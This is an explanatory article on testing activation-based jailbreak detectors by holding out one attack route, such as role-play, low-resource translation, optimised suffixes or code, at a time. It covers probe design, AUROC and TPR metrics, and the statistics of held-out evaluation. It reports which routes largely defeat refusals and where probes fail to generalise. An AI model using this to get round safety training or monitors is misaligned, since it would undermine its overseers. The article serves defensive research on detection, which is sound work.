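# Leave-one-route-out validation of activation-based detectors for harmful behaviour switches

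## Activation probes, attack routes and the switch from refusal to compliance

Leave-one-route-out validation is a way to test detectors of attacks on language models. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found many ways to get an answer anyway, such as role-play, translation into a rare language, and strings of characters optimised by a search algorithm. Some detectors look for these attacks in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In leave-one-route-out validation, an evaluator trains such a detector on every kind of attack in a collection except one, then tests it on the missing kind. This estimates how well the detector would work against an attack its developers had never seen.

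Companies already use such detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), Anthropic uses them in many of its products to screen text from outside tools for planted instructions.

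### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation, which the next layer updates partly with information from earlier tokens. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation at layer ℓ and token position t as h(ℓ,t). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

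A detector has to read activations at particular layers and tokens. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reads the last layer at the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole request. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, also use the last token of the prompt, but average its activations over all layers. Kramár's group uses one middle layer and, in the simplest version, averages over all tokens. The choice can affect accuracy a good deal. When Fomin moved the reading a few tokens later, to the end of the marker that opens the model's reply, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on one collection of harmful requests and fell from 71% to 29% on a collection of e-mail attacks.

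A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Suppose activations had only three entries, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.3. The score w·h + b is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. A logistic function maps this score to about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags the prompt if the result is above its threshold, so it would flag this prompt with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. Training adjusts w and b so that the outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and it doesn't change the language model.

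The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and w·h is a coordinate, a single number that measures how far h lies along that direction. Chua and colleagues find a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaling the difference to length one. Kirch and colleagues also train nonlinear probes, small neural networks that take the same activations and still output one number, though it is no longer a projection on a direction. All these methods add little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on defences for deployed models, gives the same reason for using linear probes, which it applies token by token while the model is still writing.

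### One request, three routes

The behaviour switch is the change from refusing a harmful request to complying with it, and each way of causing that change is a route. For example, a safety-trained model will usually refuse a plain request for an e-mail that impersonates a bank and asks the customer for a password. The same model might write the e-mail if the user asks it to play a consultant preparing a staff exercise, or if the user makes the request in Zulu. Studies usually speak of jailbreaks, and call a route an attack family or an attack method. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) defines jailbreaks as changes to a prompt that make a model give harmful responses it had previously refused.

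The example is invented, but the effect is large in practice. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) gave four open models the same harmful requests with and without a role-play frame. Depending on the model and the request set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain requests and 0 to 10.4% of the framed ones. For three of the four models, the framed prompts also lacked a standard system message, so the frame may not account for the whole drop. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested translation with 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of them on average in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and 97% in Zulu.

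The boundaries between attack routes depend partly on how researchers choose to count them. Kirch's group counts 35 attack methods, and Ball's counts 25. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, count twelve families, three of which are persuasive paraphrases that differ only in which language model wrote them. Holding out one of those three and training on the other two would hardly test a new route.

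### Why routes might leave different traces

A model that refuses a request has, loosely, detected that the request is harmful and turned that into a refusal. An attack can interfere with either step. Chua and colleagues estimated a direction for harmfulness from activations at the last token of the instruction, and a direction for refusal from activations at a token just after it. They then measured where three kinds of successful attack fell along these directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that give the model a persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Prompts reworded by a second language model scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal, but Llama still complied with them. Requests hidden in program code scored low on both, close to ordinary harmless prompts.

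Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the average difference between the two in the model's activations. In late layers, when role-play had reversed a refusal, 75–80% of the usual difference remained at the tokens of the request, but only 9–14% remained at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused despite the role-play, 26–30% remained at the tokens that introduce the reply. A probe that reads the request and a probe that reads the start of the reply would therefore give quite different readings of the same attack. A signal of harm can also remain after refusal disappears without a persona prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this for some prompts in a comparison that covered optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates.

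Translation behaves as more than one route. Ifebi and colleagues report that for languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations did not reach far enough along the refusal direction for the model to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's performance fell to near chance in the late layers. Spelling languages such as Korean or Hindi in Latin letters seems to destroy the harm signal even earlier. This attack worked on Llama 99% of the time for both languages.

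### The one-coordinate hypothesis

The one-coordinate hypothesis is that a single projection tracks a model's switch from refusal to compliance. Under this hypothesis, a given model has one direction v and one cut-off c such that, for harmful requests, v·h is above c when the model will refuse and below c when it will comply. The same v and c work for every attack route, including routes that were not used to find v. A weaker form keeps the direction but lets the cut-off differ from route to route.

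Ifebi and colleagues model refusal this way, as a projection that must pass a threshold, and estimate the direction from English prompts. Kirch and colleagues call the broader idea the "Universality Hypothesis" and trace it through earlier work, including the finding that one direction mediates refusal. Ball and colleagues lean towards it because a correction they derived from one type of jailbreak often worked against others. If the hypothesis holds, a developer building a monitor can find the direction with today's attacks and use it to detect next year's.

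Alternatively, each attack route may need its own direction, with one for role-play, another for translation and a third for optimised suffixes. There would then be no way to know in advance which direction the next attack will need. An intermediate possibility is that a handful of directions each cover several routes.

The scattered positions in the previous section are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is right. Plain harmful requests scored high on both of Chua's directions, and every attack scored low on at least one. A single number that combines the two scores, such as their sum, might still separate the refused requests from all three attacks, depending on the sizes of the shifts. Routes that differ inside the model can still share one consequence, and a detector only needs to pick up that consequence.

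### Measuring a detector: AUROC and TPR at fixed FPR

Most studies summarise a detector with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, positives tend to score lower than negatives.

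Suppose a probe scores five attacks at 0.97, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and ten harmless prompts at 0.95, 0.90 and eight values below 0.5. The top attack outscores all ten harmless prompts, and each of the other four outscores eight. The attack therefore scores higher in 42 of the 50 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

However, a monitor in use needs a threshold, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. At a million harmless prompts a day, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. The second common measure is therefore the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks the monitor catches, at a fixed limit on the share of harmless prompts it may flag. In the example, a limit of 10% allows one false alarm, so the threshold has to stay at 0.90 and the probe catches one attack in five. With a limit of 20%, the threshold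 can drop below 0.70 and the probe catches all five, although the AUROC is 0.84 in both cases.

Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a budget α at the score that a share α of harmless calibration prompts exceeds, which requires no attack examples. They report results at budgets of 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and 1%. They compute the TPR separately for each attack family, since an average can hide a family that the detector misses almost entirely.

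### Intent labels and success labels

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a positive. An intent label records whether the prompt is harmful or malicious, while a success label records whether the model produced harmful output. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the first as H(x), which depends only on the prompt x, and the second as Y_m(x), which also depends on the target model m, the decoding method and the judge. A jailbreak attempt that the model refuses has H = 1 and Y = 0.

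A score that detects harmful intent can rank successful attacks below failed ones. Luo and colleagues trained a score on intent, using the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and applied it to requests inside jailbreak wrappers. The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.803. Of the 100 harmful requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The score's AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures was 0.220, meaning that a random successful attack outscored a random failed one only 22% of the time.

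The behaviour switch is defined by what the model does, so success labels bear directly on the one-coordinate hypothesis. A probe trained on intent labels instead tests whether signs of a harmful purpose stay readable across routes. For a company that wants to block attacks, this may be the more useful test. The model answers both harmless prompts and successful attacks, so a coordinate that tracks only refusal puts them on the same side.

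Success labels are also a problem because someone has to grade the answers, usually another language model, and graders disagree about what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used graders and notes that one may accept a response that another rejects. The studies above also define success differently. Ifebi's group counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success, whereas Chowdhury's separates refusals, harmful compliance and everything else.

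### Why a random split cannot test the hypothesis

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Kirch and colleagues did this first, using labels for whether each attack succeeded and an 80/20 split in which every attack type appeared on both sides. Their probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. This is a good result for known attacks, but it provides very little evidence of a coordinate shared across attack types.

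As a toy example, suppose role-play raises the first entry of the activation by one, translation the second and an optimised suffix the third, and all entries are zero when the model refuses. Although the three routes have nothing in common, a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) separates every successful attack from every refusal and gets a perfect score on a random split. If the suffix attacks are removed from the training data, nothing in that data favours putting weight on the third entry, and the probe may well end up with weights (1, 1, 0). It would still get a perfect score on a random split of the remaining data, but its output for suffix attacks would be the same as for refusals.

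Real activations contain many such route-specific signals. Ball and colleagues found that the shift a jailbreak causes in the activations clusters by jailbreak type, even for optimised suffixes that read as gibberish and differ from prompt to prompt. The signal may also be unrelated to attacks. Fomin points out that a probe can score well on a mixed collection by treating anything formatted like one jailbreak dataset as malicious and anything formatted like an office e-mail as harmless. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. Kale and Vishwanath note that testing on fresh examples cannot expose a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data.

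Holding out a whole route removes its signals from training, and researchers have given the procedure many names. Kirch and colleagues refer to held-out attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses "leave-one-attack-family-out". *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses "leave-one-attack-out" (LOAO) for a detector that relies on the text's predictability and needs only a threshold tuned on the remaining families. Fomin adapted "leave-one-dataset-out" (LODO) from the older machine learning term "leave-one-domain-out", and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) and *Latent Undertow* (2026) also use it, with 13 and 29 datasets respectively. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) uses "leave-one-benchmark-out" (LOBO). Fomin also uses "leave-one-category-out" (LOCO) for holding out a whole class of attack, such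 as all jailbreaks or all planted instructions. The names are not interchangeable, because one dataset can contain many routes and the same route can appear in several datasets.

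## How leave-one-route-out validation is carried out

Suppose an evaluator has K routes, with a set of attack prompts for each (D₁ to D_K), and a pool of harmless prompts. Leave-one-route-out validation repeats the same experiment K times, removing a different route each time. Each repetition is called a fold. The removed route must not influence the probe's weights, settings or threshold.

### The procedure

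When the labels mark intent, the steps are:

1. Assign every attack prompt to exactly one route.
2. Divide the harmless prompts into three parts with no overlap, for training, calibration and testing.
3. Remove one route, k, with all its prompts.
4. Choose the layer, the token position and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights, which stops the probe from fitting quirks of the training data). Use only the other K − 1 routes and the harmless training prompts.
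5. Train a probe with these settings on all the remaining routes.
6. Set the threshold on the harmless calibration prompts, at the chosen false-positive budget.
7. Score the removed route and the harmless test prompts. Record the AUROC, the TPR at the threshold and the false-positive rate that actually results.
8. Put the route back, remove the next one and start again from step 3.

If the labels record whether each attack succeeded, the evaluator removes both the held-out route's successful and failed attacks from the training data, and uses the harmless prompts only to set the threshold.

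*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* evaluates a detector on four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Each fold left one family out of both training and validation, while the other three supplied 80% of their prompts for training and 20% for validation. The harmless prompts were split 70/20/10 between training, validation and testing. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms.

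Some studies skip step 8. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trains on two attack families from one dataset and tests on a third, without rotating which family is held out. This tests an unfamiliar attack, but the third family may be the easiest of the three, and there is no way to tell from a single split.

Step 4 also covers any processing that learns from the data, such as rescaling the activations or keeping only their most informative entries. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with random labels, where no classifier should do better than about 50%. Selecting features on the full data before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them inside each fold gave 51.7%.

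### The score for a route and the gap

Let f₋ₖ be the probe trained without route k, B the harmless test prompts and M the metric, such as AUROC. The held-out score for route k is

Uₖ = M(f₋ₖ; Dₖ, B)

and the generalisation gap is

Gₖ = Sₖ − Uₖ

where Sₖ is the score for familiar routes. There are two ways to obtain Sₖ. The evaluator can train another probe with part of route k included and test it on the rest of route k. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep f₋ₖ and test it on fresh prompts from the routes it was trained on.

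The first option is usually better because it keeps the test route the same and changes only the training data. Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on translated prompts with translations in its training data, and 0.68 without them. The gap is only 0.02, so the route is hard for the probe, but its novelty makes little difference. An evaluator using the second option might compare 0.68 on translations with 0.97 on role-play and wrongly attribute the whole difference to novelty.

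Removing a large route from the training set also makes the set smaller, which can lower the detector's score by itself. An evaluator can check for this by removing the same number of prompts at random from all routes and measuring how much the score falls.

### What counts as one route

A route can be a single attack method, a dataset or a whole category of attack. Holding out a method simulates the arrival of one new technique, while holding out a category simulates a kind of attack that nobody has collected before. Baygin's group argues more generally that the held-out unit should be whatever will be new when the classifier is in use.

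Kirch and colleagues held out one method at a time, but rotated through only the ten most successful of their 35. Some such restriction is hard to avoid when examples are labelled by whether the attack succeeded, because the median method succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, about 12 of 300.

Closely related methods need to be grouped into a single route. Tehabsim and colleagues use twelve families, which include the three sets of persuasive paraphrases mentioned earlier, two methods in which a second language model refines the prompt (PAIR and TAP), and two that rely on optimised suffixes (SAA and nanoGCG). Merging each of these groups would leave eight routes. Fomin merges two password-extraction datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because they share a system prompt and an objective. He also warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the gap when datasets share a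 methodology. In his data, holding out whole categories lowered average accuracy by a further 2.6 points.

The evaluator should settle the grouping before looking at any results. Otherwise it's easy to raise the average by splitting a route that transfers well into three, or by merging a difficult route with a similar, easier one.

### Which harmless prompts to use

A held-out AUROC compares attacks with harmless prompts, so changing the harmless prompts can change it even if the attacks stay the same. Trivia questions are easy to tell from jailbreaks, but innocent questions about poisons or break-ins are harder. A probe that has learned to react to dangerous topics will score many of these innocent questions above real attacks.

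The threshold depends even more directly on the harmless prompts. In Tehabsim's experiments, one detector with a threshold set to flag 5% of curated instructions flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. The number of prompts also matters. The researchers calculate that with their calibration set of 200 prompts, chance alone could raise a nominal 5% rate to about 9%.

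The same harmless prompt can also appear in more than one dataset, so unless the evaluator removes duplicates, a probe may be tested on prompts it was trained to classify as harmless. Fomin found exact duplicates amounting to 10.5% across his 18 datasets, all of them harmless prompts such as stock instructions and e-mail headers.

### When the same requests recur under every attack

Most collections of attacks apply every method to the same fixed list of harmful requests. Kirch and colleagues, for example, applied all 35 methods to the same 300 requests. Differences between methods therefore can't come from differences in what the attacker asked for. But when they hold out one method, the probe has already trained on the same requests in nine other forms, and they don't describe holding out requests separately.

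Using the same requests in the training and held-out attack methods makes the test easier. Suppose the model tends to comply with mild requests, such as one for an insulting joke, and refuse severe ones, whichever attack method is used. A probe trained on success labels can learn to recognise the individual mild requests. Those requests will also succeed more often under the held-out method, so the AUROC will be above 0.5 even if the probe has learned nothing about how attacks work.

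To test the probe on new requests as well as a new route, the evaluator divides the requests into, say, five groups. In each fold, the evaluator holds out one route and one group of requests, trains the probe on the remaining routes and groups, and tests it on the held-out route with the held-out requests. Ten routes and five groups give 50 folds. Testing the same probes on the held-out route with familiar requests, and on familiar routes with the held-out requests, shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the new route and how much from the new requests.

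Luo and colleagues avoid the overlap differently. They wrote five jailbreak templates and gave each of their 100 harmful requests only one of them, with 20 requests per template, so removing a template also removes its requests. However, those 20 requests may happen to be harder or easier than the other 80, and the measured gap would include that difference.

A route can also contain too few distinct requests. Tehabsim's group found that the 500 released prompts for SAA, a suffix attack, all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. A score on this route might depend more on the request than on the attack, so the group built a new version with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, the AUROC of MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, fell from 0.918 to 0.851. At the 5% budget, MTK caught almost none of the attacks in either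 version.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) holds out only the requests, testing its detector on jailbreaks whose goals were absent from calibration, and finds mostly small drops in performance. This suggests that the detector generalises to new requests, but it isn't evidence about new methods.

### Choosing settings without the held-out route

The protocol comes from research on domain generalisation, which involves training a classifier on several kinds of data so that it works on another kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each algorithm trains on three of these styles, or domains, and is tested on the fourth.

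They faced another form of the request problem in one collection, where the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain. They gave each domain its own digits because they regarded reuse as leaking test data into training.

Their main concern was how to choose an algorithm's settings. Many papers did not explain how they had done it, which left open the possibility that researchers had tuned on the test domain, a practice the two call "not methodologically sound". They compared three methods:

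- **Training-domain validation:** set aside part of each training domain and choose the settings that work best on those parts combined.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation:** hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average on the domains left out.
- **Oracle selection:** choose the settings that work best on data from the test domain itself.

For ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples, oracle selection raised the overall average from 67.0% to 68.9%. Its effect on individual comparisons could be much larger. In one collection of coloured digits, the link between colour and label varies across domains. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to find features that work in every domain, scored 51.8% there with training-domain validation, against 52.0% for ordinary training. With oracle selection, it scored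 70.2% against 58.5%. Tuning on the test domain would therefore have made the method look clearly better than ordinary training, although it had no advantage when settings were chosen fairly.

Probes have the same weakness, since Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers to choose from. Suppose the true AUROC on an unfamiliar route is 0.70 at every layer, and measurement error scatters the observed values around it with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 observed values will be about 0.78 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are in fact correlated, so the bias would be smaller, but still upward. Some layers also do perform better than others, but an evaluator who picks the best one for the held-out route is using knowledge of an attack that, by assumption, no one has seen yet.

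Studies differ in how they choose a probe's layer and regularisation. Tehabsim's group chose the layer for their linear probe by five-fold cross-validation on 1,600 reference prompts, without using the jailbreaks. Luo's group selected regularisation inside each fold when they trained on success labels, and nested cross-validation, in which a separate inner loop makes the choice, reproduced their scores. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), a study of instructions that are dangerous only when a machine acts on them, uses the layer with the highest cross-validation accuracy on the training set and states that this isn't fully nested.

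Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model by average accuracy on the held-out datasets, so his selection wasn't nested either. On Llama-3.1-8B, that average ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% over seven combinations of layer and position. Choosing this way inflates the held-out score and makes the gap look smaller, so it can't explain why he found a large one.

In step 4, the evaluator can validate on a random part of the remaining routes or run a second leave-one-route-out loop among them. Both give a fair test because neither uses the removed route to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, with ordinary training, the second loop scored 63.8%, against 67.0% for validation on a random part of the training domains, although the loop seems better suited to the purpose because it favours settings that transfer. Most of the difference came from the coloured digits. With five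 routes, the inner loop tests settings on probes trained on only three, which may be too few to show what transfers.

The inner loop also multiplies the work. With C combinations of settings, the number of probes to train is

K × ((K − 1) × C + 1)

With 32 layers, two token positions and four strengths of regularisation, C = 256, and ten routes then require 23,050 probes. Trying only five layers cuts this to 3,610. The evaluator can store the activations, so the language model has to process each prompt only once.

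### Mean, worst-route and pooled scores

The following invented figures give the AUROC for each of five routes, first with the route in the training data and then without it.

| Route | Seen | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Translation | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Persuasion | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Program code | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
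| Mean | 0.976 | 0.752 | 0.224 |

The held-out scores average 0.752, but no route scores close to that mean. The probe does well on three routes, poorly on one, and on program code it ranks attacks below harmless prompts more often than not. The worst-route score, 0.40, matters most if attackers can search for the route the probe handles worst. It is also fragile, because it comes from one fold and tends to fall as the evaluator adds routes.

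Averaging over repeated runs can hide just as much. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applies leave-one-attack-out testing to network-attack detectors, training each one five times with different random seeds. One neural network caught 88.2% of the traffic from an unfamiliar botnet with one seed and none with the other four, for an average of about 18%. This problem affects nonlinear probes but is largely absent from linear probes trained by logistic regression, which has a single best solution for given data and settings.

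A pooled summary combines the predictions from all folds before calculating a metric. For the share of attacks caught, the only effect is to give larger routes more weight. If a probe catches 95% of 9,000 role-play prompts and 40% of 1,000 translated ones, the pooled rate is 89.5% and the mean over routes is 67.5%. The pooled rate estimates performance on a similar mixture of attacks, while the mean gives every route equal weight.

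Pooling is a bigger problem for AUROC, because each fold has its own probe and different probes' scores may be on different scales. Suppose one probe scores every attack 0.9 and every harmless prompt 0.6, while another scores its attacks 0.5 and its harmless prompts 0.2. Each probe has a perfect AUROC of 1, but in the pooled scores the second probe's attacks rank below the first probe's harmless prompts. If all the groups are the same size, a quarter of the attack-harmless pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

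*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling tends to bias AUROC downwards, and that averaging over the folds removes the bias but increases variance in small datasets. The bias arises because a fold with many positives leaves few for training, so its probe tends to give that fold low scores. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements in reading, measured the effect by shuffling the labels, which should give an AUROC of 0.5. When the classifier had to separate native from non-native readers and the folds were unbalanced, the pooled average was 0.41.

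Fomin's main results are pooled AUROCs. He weights the two classes equally in training, which should remove much of this bias, but he also reports that the best threshold varies widely between folds. Some of the drop in his pooled AUROC may therefore come from differences in score scale between folds rather than from worse ranking within each dataset.

He had a practical reason to pool, since six of his datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. AUROC compares scores between the two classes, so it can't be computed on a fold that contains only one. On such a fold, the evaluator can measure only the share of attacks caught or the share of harmless prompts flagged. Where the labels mark intent, the evaluator can still compute AUROC by testing every removed route against the same set of harmless prompts.

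The shortage is harder to fix with success labels. Three of Luo's five templates produced only two successes each. Moving one of two successes from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.5, so the group didn't calculate a separate AUROC for each template.

### How much a handful of routes can show

The five held-out scores in the table have a standard deviation of 0.236. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.105, and the 95% interval from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom is

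0.752 ± 2.776 × 0.105 = 0.752 ± 0.29

The AUROC interval runs from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 1.04, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. The interval for the mean gap, 0.224 ± 0.30, includes zero even though all five gaps are positive.

More prompts per route would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between routes. With 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts per route, the standard error of the 0.62 for optimised suffixes is only about 0.02. If the spread between routes stayed the same, 20 routes would narrow the interval to about ±0.11, while a hundred times as many prompts on the same five routes would leave it at about ±0.29. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where ten thousand images from three centres still amount to only three tests of transfer to a new centre. They recommend showing the result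 for each centre.

Published intervals often measure only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for a pooled AUROC based on 105,034 prompts. This interval covers how the AUROC might vary with other prompts from the same 17 datasets. His 17 held-out accuracies have a mean of 80.6%, and the t calculation gives an interval of about ±8.4 points. Tehabsim's group also resample prompts, and they state that their intervals don't measure generalisation to unseen attack strategies.

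Shared requests further reduce the effective number of tests. In one analysis, Luo's group had 23 combinations of models, attacks and graders, all built on the same 200 requests. Allowing for that overlap, they estimated that the 23 results carried as much information as about 2.5 independent ones, and decided against a test that would have counted each result separately.

Even the interval of ±0.29 is rough, because the t formula assumes independent results. With five routes, any two folds share three of their four training routes, so an oddity in one route affects four of the five probes. The formula also assumes that the routes are a random sample of all possible attacks, but they are published attacks that were easy to run, and the next attack may be unlike any of them.

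## Held-out attacks when the probe predicts whether the attack succeeds

The one-coordinate hypothesis concerns the switch from refusal to compliance, so the most direct test uses success labels and an attack route the probe has never seen. Few studies have done this. Kirch and colleagues used ten attack methods on five models, and their probes mostly did badly on the unseen method. Luo and colleagues used five jailbreak templates on one model and found only a small drop in performance. The two results look contradictory because the experiments measured different things.

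### Ten held-out methods on five models

Kirch and colleagues gave each model their 300 harmful requests, each in plain words and under each of the 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The methods include personas, requests for an answer written as an encyclopaedia article, strings of example dialogues, digits in place of letters, encodings and optimised suffixes.

A language model grader from the HarmBench benchmark classified each answer by whether it carried out the harmful request. An answer with warnings could still count as a success, but a vague or incoherent one could not. As a check, the researchers also ran a second grader, StrongREJECT. The attack success rates from the two graders had a rank correlation of 0.82 across models and attack datasets.

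Most attacks failed. On four of the models, between 4.8% and 12.4% of all prompts succeeded. On the fifth, Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning, 35.9% succeeded. They balanced the data so that half the examples were successes, then trained three kinds of probe on the last prompt token: a linear probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network) with one hidden layer of eight units, and a two-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use.

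The held-out test used the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out one at a time. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy on methods seen in training, then the means printed in the paper's chart of held-out results.

| Model | Prompts that succeeded | Linear, familiar methods | Linear, held-out chart | Transformer, held-out chart | MLP, held-out chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.6% | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
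| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Ministral-8B | 35.9% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The linear probe's mean accuracy is lower on held-out attacks than on familiar ones for every model, by 10 points on Ministral and 40 on Qwen. The more flexible probes don't solve the problem, since they do better than the linear probe only on Gemma and Qwen and worse on the other three models.

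The printed means probably include a test with nothing held out, which would make the held-out results look slightly better than they were. For each model and probe, the chart has ten bars for held-out methods, with 300 prompts each, and an eleventh for this test, with 600 prompts. (The ten methods have 3,000 prompts between them, so the 600 may be a random fifth.) Next to each mean, the chart also gives the share of bars above 80% accuracy. These shares are 0, 9.1%, 18.2%, 27.3%, 36.4% and 45.5%, all multiples of one eleventh, so they appear to count all eleven bars.

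If the means also cover eleven bars, the familiar test can be taken out again. Suppose it had the familiar accuracy in the table. For Gemma's linear probe, the mean over the ten held-out methods is then

(11 × 0.47 − 0.77) / 10 = 0.44

The same calculation gives about 0.60 and 0.62 for the two Llama models, 0.78 for Ministral and 0.37 for Qwen. These are estimates, because the familiar bar comes from a different test set. But even if that bar were at 100%, removing it would lower each mean by at most about six points.

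### Accuracy when few attacks succeed

Several of these means are below 0.5, and Kirch and colleagues remark that accuracy on unseen attacks often falls below random guessing. Because the held-out sets were not balanced, such low accuracy does not necessarily show that the probes ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

The held-out sets are too large to have been balanced between successful and failed attacks. The best attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, so a balanced test set for that attack could contain at most 84 prompts. Every held-out set has 300. Each set therefore seems to contain all the requests for its attack, whatever the success rate.

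If p is the share of attacks that succeed, accuracy is

p × (share of successes the probe recognises) + (1 − p) × (share of failures it recognises)

When p is small, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the probe classifies the failures. Suppose 30 of 300 prompts succeed. One probe scores every success above every failure, but its threshold is too low, so it also predicts success for 160 of the 270 failures. Its accuracy is (30 + 110) / 300 = 0.47, although its AUROC is 1. Another probe gives every prompt the same low score, so it predicts failure for all of them. Its accuracy is 0.90, although its AUROC is 0.5.

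High accuracies are therefore as hard to interpret as low ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, a rule that always predicts that the attack fails would be right at least 86% of the time on every held-out method. Four of the linear probe's eleven bars for this model are above 80%, but this is no evidence that the probe learned anything that transfers to held-out methods.

Still, the rarity of success can't by itself explain why accuracy fell. On familiar methods, Gemma's linear probe correctly classified 75% of successes and 80% of failures. If those rates had held for a new method, accuracy would have stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 for any success rate p. Since it fell to about 0.44 on average, the probe must have predicted success for many more of the failed attacks.

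This may have happened because the new method raised the scores of successful and failed prompts alike, without changing their order. The direction would then still separate the two, and only the cut-off would be wrong, which the weaker form of the one-coordinate hypothesis allows. Or the method may have disrupted the order, which would count against both forms. An AUROC for each held-out method would distinguish these explanations, but the chart gives only accuracy.

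### How recognising the method can look like predicting success

High accuracy on familiar attack methods can also be misleading, because some methods succeed much more often than others. A probe can score well by identifying the method, even if it can't predict which of that method's prompts will succeed.

Suppose method A succeeds on 150 of 300 requests and method B on none. A balanced sample has 150 successes, all from A, and 150 failures, about 50 from A and 100 from B. A probe that predicts success for every A prompt and failure for every B prompt gets 250 of 300 right, or 83%, which is about what the real probes achieved.

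Such a probe would tend to give all prompts from a new method similar scores, putting them all on the same side of the threshold. If 10% of those prompts succeed, accuracy is then either 10% or 90%. This would help explain why some held-out methods in the chart score above 80% while the averages are so low. Kirch and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, but a predictor that knows only each method's success rate would be a more informative baseline.

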